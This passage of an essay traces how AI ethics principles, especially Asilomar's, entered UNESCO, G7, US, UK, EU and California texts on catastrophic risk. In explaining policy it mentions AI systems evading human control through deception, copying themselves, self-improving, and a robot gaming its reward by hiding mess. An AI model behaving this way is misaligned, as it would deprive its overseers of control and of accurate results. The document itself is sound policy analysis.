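Six G20 countries had not accepted the OECD's text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Their support brought the number of states behind the five principles to 48. Russia already knew the text, since two Russians had sat on AIGO. The other five had sent nobody to the group and had a few weeks to consider principles that the OECD had already adopted. If the phrase "human determination" came from the Universal Guidelines, China endorsed a phrase from a coalition of privacy campaigners, very likely without knowing it.

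### UNESCO's working paper

UNESCO began with a study by its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST). On the basis of this study, member states decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 people from all of UNESCO's regions, who were free to choose the content of the first draft. The secretariat gave them the working paper, dated 10 April, as a starting point.

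Non-governmental sets of principles are much easier to find here than at the OECD. The paper opens with a quotation from John Havens, who ran IEEE's ethics initiative. Its sources include the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal and Toronto declarations, the Universal Guidelines, the OpenAI Charter, the Partnership's tenets and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. It also lists the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines, but puts them under "Member States sources", although the government did not write them.

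A long table of possible principles probably mattered more, since it let the experts compare wording without opening the sources. It quotes the Montreal, IEEE and UNI principles beside the OECD's text but none of the 23 Asilomar Principles, so an expert who relied on the table would not have seen them.

The table also omitted some of the cautionary content in the sets it quoted. In the row for Montreal's "Prudence principle", the secretariat pasted the text of a different principle, on human responsibility, so Montreal's duty to anticipate harmful consequences is missing. UNI's tenth principle, on an arms race and autonomous weapons, is the only one of its ten missing from both this table and a companion table of policy actions. The IEEE entries are dated 2019 but match the five general principles of the 2017 version rather than the eight in the First Edition.

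To decide what to include, the secretariat looked for "emerging convergence", relying partly on surveys that count how often each principle appears. In one such survey, fairness appeared in every document, and safety and security in 81%. This is a sensible way to find what nearly everyone accepts, but it tends to overlook serious warnings that only a few groups have given, because those always score low.

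COMEST's twelve principles did not include safety, so the working paper added it under "other relevant principles". COMEST was firmer about human control, which it wanted "at all times". In connection with peace, it wrote that AI "should never operate out of human control". The working paper warned that human control could sometimes be harmful. That is a fair point, since a car's automatic brakes save lives by acting before the driver can. In a 2017 report, COMEST had mentioned an off switch as one way to control robots.

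### The clause on catastrophic harms

The experts finished a complete text by 15 May 2020. Paragraph 40 of UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) called for continuous support for strategic research on the safety and security risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", to "avoid catastrophic harms". The draft did not define "long-term AI", which presumably meant something like AGI.

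UNESCO's sentence probably came from the Beijing AI Principles rather than the Asilomar list. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, was one of the 24 experts. The sentence has the same subject as the Beijing clause on long-term planning, and both use the words "strategic", "research" and "potential". The preamble also named the little-known Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which came from Zeng's institute, but not the far better-known Asilomar list. Another expert could have written the sentence, but the shared wording and Zeng's involvement in both documents make him the most likely source.

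UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations responded online, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 took part in deliberation workshops, some of which the Montreal team ran. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* (2020) was a joint contribution from UN agencies. The consultation produced over 50,000 comments, or about 2,000 for each expert, and the expert group had only until early September to revise its text.

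| Subject | First version, May 2020 | First draft, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Risks of "long-term AI", to avoid "catastrophic harms" | Risks "of AI technologies" |
| Human control | People may sometimes "share control" with AI | People may sometimes "rely on" AI |
| Life-and-death decisions | No rule | "Final human determination should apply" |
| Sharing code or data | Not usually part of transparency | May be necessary where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable |
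| AI's long-term effects | Could challenge people's sense of "experience and consciousness" | Could challenge people's sense of "experience and agency" |

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) keeps the sentence on research but moves it to a section on policy. The sentence still mentions "strategic research on potential safety and security risks", but no longer mentions "long-term AI" or "catastrophic harms". Respondents may have asked for these cuts, or the experts may have shortened the sentence when they moved it. Governments could attend the experts' meeting as observers, so one of them may have objected informally. But the formal round of government comments had not yet begun, so the cuts did not result from negotiations between states.

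The revision made other parts of the text stricter. The new rule on life-and-death decisions resembles Montreal's clause reserving the decision to kill for human beings, and the change on sharing code moves closer to Montreal's requirement that authorities have access to it. But the experts had 50,000 comments to draw on, so neither resemblance is strong evidence of Montreal's influence. They also added the Toronto Declaration to the preamble, which then named every document listed under "Declarations" in the working paper except Asilomar, one of the three.

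### What the states changed

Forty-eight member states sent comments by the end of 2020. Representatives of 102 states then met online in April and June 2021, as UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records. Delegates covered so little of the text in the first session that they held 12 more days of consultations before the second, dealing with more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

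One of their changes weakened an idea that the Universal Guidelines had listed first. The September draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision about them. Some governments wanted to use the word "right" only for rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the states agreed to drop it here but keep it for privacy. The revised text still says that people should know when an algorithm has, for example, refused them a loan.

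The states kept other clauses despite objections. Singapore worried that sharing code could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and Russia and Iran had concerns about protecting whistle-blowers. The states also kept a sentence against giving AI systems legal personality, although Japan commented that it was important "not to close the door" on the question. Japan's position resembles the Japanese society's article on AI as a possible member of society, but Japan's delegates could have taken this position without it.

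UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 24 November 2021. The later stages strengthened the draft in some places and diluted it in others. The final text extends the rule on human determination to decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, and opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. However, it drops the list of named principle sets, and the preamble refers only in general terms to frameworks from companies, professional organisations and non-governmental organisations. The adopted text therefore does not show that the experts had consulted the IEEE, Montreal and UNI principles.

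China was a member of UNESCO at the time, but the United States was not and took part in the negotiations only as an observer. The OECD's Recommendation had the support of the United States but not China, so in 2021 the G20's short text was the only one of the three that both governments supported.

### Did experts bring ideas in, or did governments pick people who agreed?

Experts may have carried ideas from the principle sets into government. It is also possible that governments appointed experts who already agreed with them, in which case the texts would have been much the same without the principle sets.

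At the OECD, AIGO's membership figures support selection as the explanation. National governments and the Commission supplied 33 of its 55 members, and most of the Recommendation's content was in governmental texts before the group first met. But governments did not pick Rotenberg, Colclough and Karachalios, who came through standing advisory bodies that exist so that outsiders can disagree with officials. The one phrase likely to have come from outside government is connected to one such member. Selection also cannot explain why controllability did not become a principle, since a government had proposed it and had sent the chair of its own expert conference to the group. The need for consensus among dozens of countries is a better explanation.

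UNESCO's experts had more freedom. States proposed nearly three amendments per paragraph of their draft, which suggests that the experts had not simply written what governments wanted to hear. They also included ideas that were absent from the OECD's text. For example, a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are people through other people. The United Kingdom asked where the paragraph came from, and it stayed in the text.

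The clause on catastrophic harms is the clearest case of an expert introducing an idea about extreme risk, but it lasted less than four months. Zeng, if he was its author, had to persuade 23 colleagues from many disciplines and regions. In their preamble, the group named bias, inequality, privacy, cultural diversity and the environment as their concerns about AI. Those concerns are enough to explain why a sentence about long-term AI had few defenders among them, without assuming that government selection played a part.

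## What happened to catastrophic-risk language in governmental texts

In October 2016, three months before the Asilomar conference, the White House described a scenario in which AI leaves humanity extinct. Such language then became rare in governmental texts. The European Commission's expert group moved AGI to a footnote in 2019, and UNESCO's experts cut their clause on catastrophic harms in 2020. When language about catastrophic risk returned in 2023, most of it came from sources newer than the principle sets.

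### The White House reports of October 2016

The White House published two reports on AI that month. In the first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of officials set out the US government's view of AI policy. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that "General AI", or AGI, was at least decades away. It then described an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving AI moves beyond human understanding or control. If computers controlled many critical systems, people could be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

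The committee called this a dystopian vision, long the subject of science fiction. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

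This argument supports measures that help whether or not the fears are justified. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, and a method that prevents this would be useful both now and in far more capable systems later. But measures such as strict controls on a system designed to rewrite its own code make sense only if the fears are justified, so the argument does not extend to them. Since the committee expected AGI to take decades, it could leave those measures to a later government.

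The second report, the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. In a short section, the plan says that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement". It calls for research on systems that check whether their behaviour still matches their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, methods for inferring what users value, and values that provably survive when a system modifies itself. Asilomar's Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving systems but does not name any.

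The White House had asked the public for information on AI, and both sides of the debate about superintelligence had replied. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints some of the replies. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, including value learning and ways to keep a system from resisting interruption. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, though it also wanted funding for AI safety engineering. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

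Each side got part of what it wanted. The research plan included value learning and quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on research priorities. A footnote cited a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk" co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, who later defended Asilomar's Principle 19. The policy report's conclusion was closer to the sceptics' view, but MIRI called the result very promising because officials had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it.

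These citations show that researchers worried about superintelligence had influenced a governmental text before any of the principle sets existed. The subject of Principle 22 may in turn have come from the research plan, since the organisers of the Asilomar conference used two White House reports in their first draft. It is at least as likely that the plan and the principle had a common source, because "recursive self-improvement" was already a standard term among the researchers involved. Either way, a later American text that uses the term need not have taken it from Asilomar.

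### How the European Parliament's warning shrank

Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, included a similar warning in her 31 May 2016 draft of the European Parliament's robotics resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). According to recital I, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps to "ensure the survival of the species".

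The legal affairs committee had cut most of this language by 27 January 2017. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". That sentence is recital P of the final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which Parliament adopted on 16 February.

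The committee weakened the warning but made stronger demands. It added a paragraph on guaranteeing that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", which was not among the draft's general principles. The draft had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their outcomes, whereas the committee wanted research into possible long-term risks. The final text no longer explains that human survival might depend on meeting these demands.

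The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Commission did not have to follow it, but had to give reasons if it refused. The warning cannot have come from Asilomar, because Delvaux finished her draft seven months before the conference.

### Two exceptions between 2018 and 2022

Few governmental texts of the next five years mentioned catastrophic risks. The OECD's 2019 principles did not. California's 2018 resolution reprinted the Asilomar list, but the Legislature's own paragraphs did not mention catastrophe.

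In June 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry issued eight governance principles. The last calls for continuous research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. It closely resembles the long-term planning clause in the Beijing AI Principles, published three weeks earlier. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing text, was a member of the ministry's committee. These connections make borrowing likely, although the two groups may have drafted their texts at the same time. The committee's text refers only to "more advanced" AI and omits the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", which the Beijing text uses.

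The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 is a clearer exception. In it, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from those of the people it should serve. The strategy appeared 14 months before the release of ChatGPT, when few other governments discussed AGI.

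The strategy's commitments were much weaker than this sentence. Two of its ten actions on governing AI dealt with long-term risk. Officials would coordinate work across government to assess it, and they would work with security agencies and leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". A department could complete both actions without preventing anything, and neither required anything of companies building AGI. The rest of the chapter was mostly about regulation that supports innovation, technical standards and ways to check AI products.

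The section on long-term risk does not cite Asilomar or any other principle set. Its vocabulary comes from AI safety research, and Britain had well-known university centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk. Officials therefore probably picked it up through direct contact with researchers rather than from the Asilomar list, published four years earlier.

### American texts before the extinction statement

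In January 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present" until they could manage the risks sufficiently. This goes further than Asilomar's Principle 21, which requires planning and mitigation but does not call for a halt to development or deployment.

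Four months later the American research plan became more explicit about the danger. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through "self-modifying AI or other means". However, the plan is less specific than before about what to do. Its chapter on safety no longer includes the four kinds of research from 2016, and the plan states only that long-term risks are difficult to quantify and need additional research.

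NITRD dates the update to 23 May 2023, one week before researchers and company heads published their statement on extinction, so the sentence cannot have come from that statement. The update reuses text from the plans of 2016 and 2019, and the 2016 plan already discussed "self-modifying systems". The sentence most likely came from the government's earlier work, though the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 may have encouraged the drafters to use the word "existential".

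### The three texts of autumn 2023

Over three days in 2023, governments issued the most prominent texts on extreme AI risks up to that point. On 30 October, the G7 published its Hiroshima documents and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Its fourth paragraph concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed substantial risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about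 such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The declaration does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. It gives companies that develop frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments promised to identify and understand the risks and, "as appropriate", to act on them.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and addresses developers directly. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several stages, in secure environments, and look out for dangers that include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last danger listed is a chain reaction whose effects could reach "up to an entire city", or an entire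 field of activity or community.

The code's drafters chose an upper limit of harm far below extinction. Losing a city of eight million people, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential, because it has only a thousandth of the world's population. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, therefore went too far in calling the code's passages on weapons and self-replication a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does.

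Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such risks were easier access to weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Companies training such models had to report their safety tests to the government. This requirement made the order the only binding text of the three, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

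### The 2023 texts and Asilomar's longer-term principles

| Asilomar principle | Bletchley Declaration | G7 code | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19: no strong assumptions about AI's upper limits | Capabilities are "hard to predict" | – | – |
| 20: AI could profoundly change the history of life | "Transformative positive potential" | – | – |
| 21: plan for catastrophic or existential risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons; harm to "an entire city" | "Serious risk" to security or public health |
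| 22: strict controls on self-improving or self-copying systems | "Issues of control" | Attention to models that copy themselves or train others | Reporting for models that could evade control |
| 23: superintelligence only for the common good | AI "for the good of all" | Priority for global challenges such as climate and health | – |

Principle 21 has the closest counterparts, but none of the three texts includes the word "existential". The G7 code comes closest to addressing self-improvement because it covers models that train other models, and such a model could train a better version of itself. Under the code, developers should pay attention to this risk "as appropriate", whereas under Principle 22 strict controls "must" apply.

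The Bletchley governments affirmed that all AI should be "for the good of all", but the resemblance to Asilomar Principle 23 is mostly superficial. A company could accept the Bletchley wording and still build superintelligence for one country's advantage if it thought that country's dominance would benefit everyone. Principle 23 at least addresses this case by ruling out superintelligence for the benefit of "one state or organization".

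### Where the 2023 wording came from

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the G7 code cites the Asilomar Principles. The code and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* both describe the OECD's AI principles as their foundation. But the OECD's 2019 text did not mention self-replicating models or weapons, so the clauses on those subjects must have come from somewhere else.

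In July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models for help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, the ability to control physical systems, the capacity to "self-replicate", and societal harms such as bias. The G7 code lists the same five items in the same order, with much of the same wording, and adds threats to democracy and the risk of a chain reaction. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on the July commitments. The legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa likewise found, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, that it builds on existing policies of the G7's members. The matching lists and Inflection's account leave little doubt that the July commitments were the code's immediate source.

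Asilomar's Principle 22 also used "self-replicate", and Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic made the July commitments, had been at the conference. But companies had a more recent reason to list self-replication as a danger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Another shared word, "commensurate", is even weaker evidence of Asilomar's influence. The G7 calls for measures "commensurate to the risks" and Principle 21 for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", but regulators have long used the word for any rule that becomes stricter as the danger grows.

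The Bletchley Declaration's language also resembles that of company research. In 2022, OpenAI described its alignment work as making AI follow "human intent". "Frontier" became the usual term for the most advanced models earlier in 2023, when several companies founded the Frontier Model Forum.

Officials' analysis probably explains why the declaration does not mention AGI. In a paper with five scenarios for AI in 2030, the UK government argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A frontier model could be dangerous "without being an AGI". On this view, governments could address the danger without first agreeing on what AGI is or when it will arrive, which must have helped in negotiations among 29 parties.

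The 2023 extinction statement influenced politicians more than it influenced the wording of the declaration governments agreed at Bletchley Park. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it a week before the summit. The statement helps explain why the governments met, but their declaration used the word "catastrophic" instead of "extinction", possibly because so many of them had to agree on the text.

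Several people from the Asilomar conference, including Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, attended the summit, but governments had negotiated the declaration beforehand and released it on the first day, so discussions at the summit could not have changed it. The second day's meeting on safety testing could not have changed it either. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten governments and the European Union met ten AI companies there.

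Asilomar's influence on these texts was probably indirect. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which quoted Principle 20, helped make extreme risks something politicians had to address. Any credit Asilomar receives for the summit belongs to the institute's later campaign, which would have been possible without the principles.

### Summits and the United Nations after 2023

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced stronger language about control. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. Sixteen companies also promised to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. "Adaptation" is close to the self-improvement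 in Principle 22, but the full phrase comes from newer research on testing models.

Later summit statements stopped emphasizing catastrophic risk. The joint statement from Paris in February 2025 concentrated on access, sustainability and jobs, and did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign it, and the British government complained that it did not adequately address national security. The declaration from New Delhi in February 2026, which more than 80 countries endorsed, including the United States and China, was mainly about spreading AI's benefits.

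In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments, both covering only non-military AI. The panel assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in general, so its members may report on loss of control, but the Assembly did not specifically ask them to cover that or catastrophe.

### Systemic risk in European law

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley. The Act now requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from these models, test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties took effect in August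 2025. The Act allows the Commission to impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so a model that spread discrimination across a continent could qualify even if it caused no deaths.

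In Recital 110, the legislators referred to what "international approaches" had identified and reproduced Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They then repeated the G7 code's examples almost word for word: weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and a chain reaction that could affect an "entire city". The July 2023 company commitments therefore reached the preamble of a European law through the G7 in less than a year. Nothing in the recital indicates that the legislators drew on Asilomar.

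A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It names four systemic risks that they must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. Companies should go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

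Bengio, who had attended Asilomar and helped write the Montreal Declaration, chaired one of the groups of independent experts who drafted the Code. He is therefore a direct personal link between the principle sets and European regulation. But his involvement is weak evidence that the principles themselves had influence, because the Montreal text did not mention loss of control and Bengio became much more worried about it in 2023.

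Most leading Western developers signed the Code, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance to the Commission in some other way.

### Catastrophic risk in California law

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

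Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets each company decide how much risk to accept in its plan.

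The definition's fixed numbers make it much easier to apply than Principle 21's "expected impact". But if a model caused ten separate accidents that each killed 40 people, none would reach the threshold, even though 400 people would die. The definition would also put an accident that seriously injured 51 people in the same category as human extinction, whereas Principle 21 would require far more effort to prevent extinction.

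### Which Asilomar ideas have legal force

The table shows which dangers each text names in the passage cited. "AGI" includes superintelligence and other AI that surpasses people.

| Date | Text and place | AGI | Loss of control | Catastrophe | Extinction or existential risk | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | US government, policy report, pp. 7–8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feb 2017 | European Parliament, resolution, recital P and paragraph 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
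| Sept 2021 | UK government, strategy, p. 60 and action 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| May 2023 | White House, research plan, p. 17 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Oct 2023 | US executive order, section 3(k) | No | Yes | No | No | Until Jan 2025 |
| Nov 2023 | UK government, Bletchley Declaration, paragraph 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act, article 55 and recital 110 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes (article 55) |
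| Sept 2025 | California Senate Bill 53, definitions | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the binding texts mentions AGI or extinction. This does not necessarily make them weaker, since a duty to keep a model under control applies whether or not anyone calls the model AGI. Legislators also had good reason to choose terms that a court could apply, because a judge can decide whether a model evaded its developer's control more easily than whether it posed an existential risk.

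Principle 21 has the most legal force of the five longer-term principles. Large developers in Europe must mitigate systemic risks, and those in California must plan for catastrophic ones. The laws do not contain the principle's central idea that these efforts should increase with a risk's expected impact, up to and including the loss of humanity's future.

Much less of Principle 22 appears in governmental texts. The European Code treats self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control, and companies that signed it must assess that danger. But neither the Act nor Senate Bill 53 limits how fast or how far a system may improve itself, or sets special controls for systems that do. A laboratory whose model designed a successor twice as capable could let that successor design the next one, if the laboratory judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria.

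Principles 19 and 20 have no legal force, and it is hard to see how they could, because they are mainly about what people should believe. Principle 23 could become law, for example by requiring developers to show who would benefit from a system before they receive a licence, but neither Europe nor California has tried this. If a company announced that it was building superintelligence to make one state dominant, it would still have to test its models and publish its safety plans, but neither law would make that purpose illegal.

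## Whether the authors had the standing to write principles for everyone

Unlike the legislators who passed the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, the people who wrote the principle sets were not elected. Yet many of the principles concern everyone, such as the Asilomar principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. The Future of Life Institute described the aim of its Asilomar conference more modestly, as discerning "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist".

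A self-appointed group could still claim some authority to write such norms if it knew the subject better than other people (expertise), gave everyone concerned a fair chance to influence the text (fair procedure), or had members who resembled or answered to the people affected (representation). A group can have one of these without the others. A panel of surgeons, for example, has expertise but does not represent patients.

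### Expertise

The case for relying on experts is that people who build or study a technology tend to notice its dangers early. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam needs no mandate to warn the village below. But whether to repair the dam, drain the lake or move the village depends partly on what the villagers value, and the engineer has no special knowledge of that.

The Asilomar list covers both technical and political questions. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists attendees including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They were well placed to judge whether anyone knew the upper limits of AI, but had much less claim to decide how widely people should share the wealth it creates (Principle 15). IEEE's chapter on AGI has a stronger claim based on expertise because most of it is technical advice to developers. The Toronto Declaration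 and the Universal Guidelines rest on legal expertise.

But experts can disagree, and a government that wanted to defer to them would have had to decide which ones to believe. The attendees at Asilomar endorsed planning for catastrophic risks, whereas most of the Japanese society's ethics committee considered the danger from AI itself remote. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired that committee, was also at Asilomar.

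### Fair procedure

A drafting procedure is fair if the people concerned can find out about it, take part on equal terms, and see what happened to their objections. Asilomar's 90% rule protected dissenting minorities among the participants, but the organisers chose who took part. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, called the participants "a select group".

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the public could read the results but not influence the agenda. They overstate the attendance as over 1,000, whereas Conn names 156 people, and they wrongly list Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, among the absent critics, although Conn names her in the group photograph. These errors don't undermine their objection, because the presence of one more critic did not make the conference open to the public.

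IEEE did much better on openness. Anyone could comment on its drafts, and IEEE described the making of version 1 as "bottom up, globally open and transparent". But a company with a policy department could easily respond to a long English document within 12 weeks, while a farmers' cooperative in Kenya probably could not.

Montreal's workshops made it easier to take part, since participants needed only a few hours and a facilitator explained the subject. But the experts still chose the final principles. Neither IEEE nor the Montreal team published a full account of which objections it had rejected and why.

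### Who took part

Complete lists of participants are rare, and few of them give people's sex, employer and country. The table shows what can be counted.

| Principle set | People | Women | Professions and employers | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 156 named attendees | About 28 (18%) | About a third of speakers from companies | Speakers mostly from US and UK institutions |
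| Ethically Aligned Design, version 1 | Over 100 contributors | No overall count | Universities, companies and governments | Largely North America and the EU |
| Montreal Declaration, final text | 18 writers | 8 (44%) | Mostly professors, going by the draft's authors | Mainly Montreal |
| Japanese Society for AI's guidelines | 9 committee members | No count | 6 academics, 2 writers, 1 consultant | Japan |

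The Asilomar figure for women, estimated from first names, matches the field. The AI Now Institute reported in 2019 that women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences. The guests therefore resembled AI researchers fairly well, but not the wider population. A random sample of 156 people from around the world would have included about 78 women, 28 people from India and 26 from Africa.

The Future of Life Institute knew about this problem. Six months before the conference, its website carried *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World* (Scherer, 2016), a post by a lawyer who later spoke at Asilomar. Scherer recalled an AI conference where all of the 15 or so speakers on the first day were men. The first women spoke later, in a group of talks on social and economic impact. Asilomar was better, but the pattern was similar. Its programme lists three women among the speakers on the first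 two days, and five on the last morning, which covered law, policy and ethics. All nine members of the panel on what would happen if people built human-level AGI were men.

The lack of representation matters most in the discussion of other people's livelihoods. The panel on what AI would mean for the economy and society consisted of Andrew McAfee of MIT, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt of Google and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union had speakers elsewhere on the programme, but no speaker came from a trade union or from an institution in Africa or South America.

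Other AI guidelines had a similar imbalance between men and women. Hagendorff found that women were 37.1% of the named authors in his sample, or 31.3% excluding three reports from the women-led AI Now Institute. He thought the imbalance affected the content. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he argued that the guidelines reflected a typically male concern with rules and calculation and neglected care and relationships.

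The Montreal Declaration offers some support for this argument. Women were nearly half of its writers, and its solidarity principle protects human relationships. But workshop participants had asked for something similar, so the sex of the writers may have made no difference.

### Where AI ethics documents came from

Jobin and colleagues recorded where the issuers of their 84 documents were based. They counted the United Kingdom separately from the European Union.

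| Base of the issuer | Documents |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 34 |
| EU institutions and member states | 19 |
| Asia (Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates) | 8 |
| Australia, Canada, Iceland and Norway | 4 |
| Africa and South America | 0 |
| International | 16 |
| Not assigned | 3 |

The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 40% of the documents. African and South American countries took part only through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues worried that the debate was "neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness". The table may understate the imbalance, because it counts IEEE's documents as international although most of IEEE's early contributors were North American or European.

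Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that their search may have favoured documents in English. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) makes it less likely that language explains the regional imbalance they found. Its mostly Brazilian team examined 200 documents and could read Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese as well as English, French and German. South America, Africa and Oceania together still supplied less than 4.5% of the documents. However, the team took most of its sample from two existing collections, so the sample may have the same gaps. The team also counted 561 male and 281 female authors.

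Roche (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, instead used references to sustainability as a proxy for the inclusion of the Global South. This is a poor proxy for who took part. Academics in Quebec, for example, wrote the Montreal Declaration, which has a whole principle on sustainable development.

### IEEE's attempt to be less Western

Personal data is an example of what a narrow group of authors can miss. In version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE's personal data committee wanted individuals to manage their own data. It proposed an "algorithmic guardian", software that would track what a person had agreed to share and negotiate with companies for them. The committee drew on European data protection law, American broadband rules, guidance from the British regulator and a survey of American adults.

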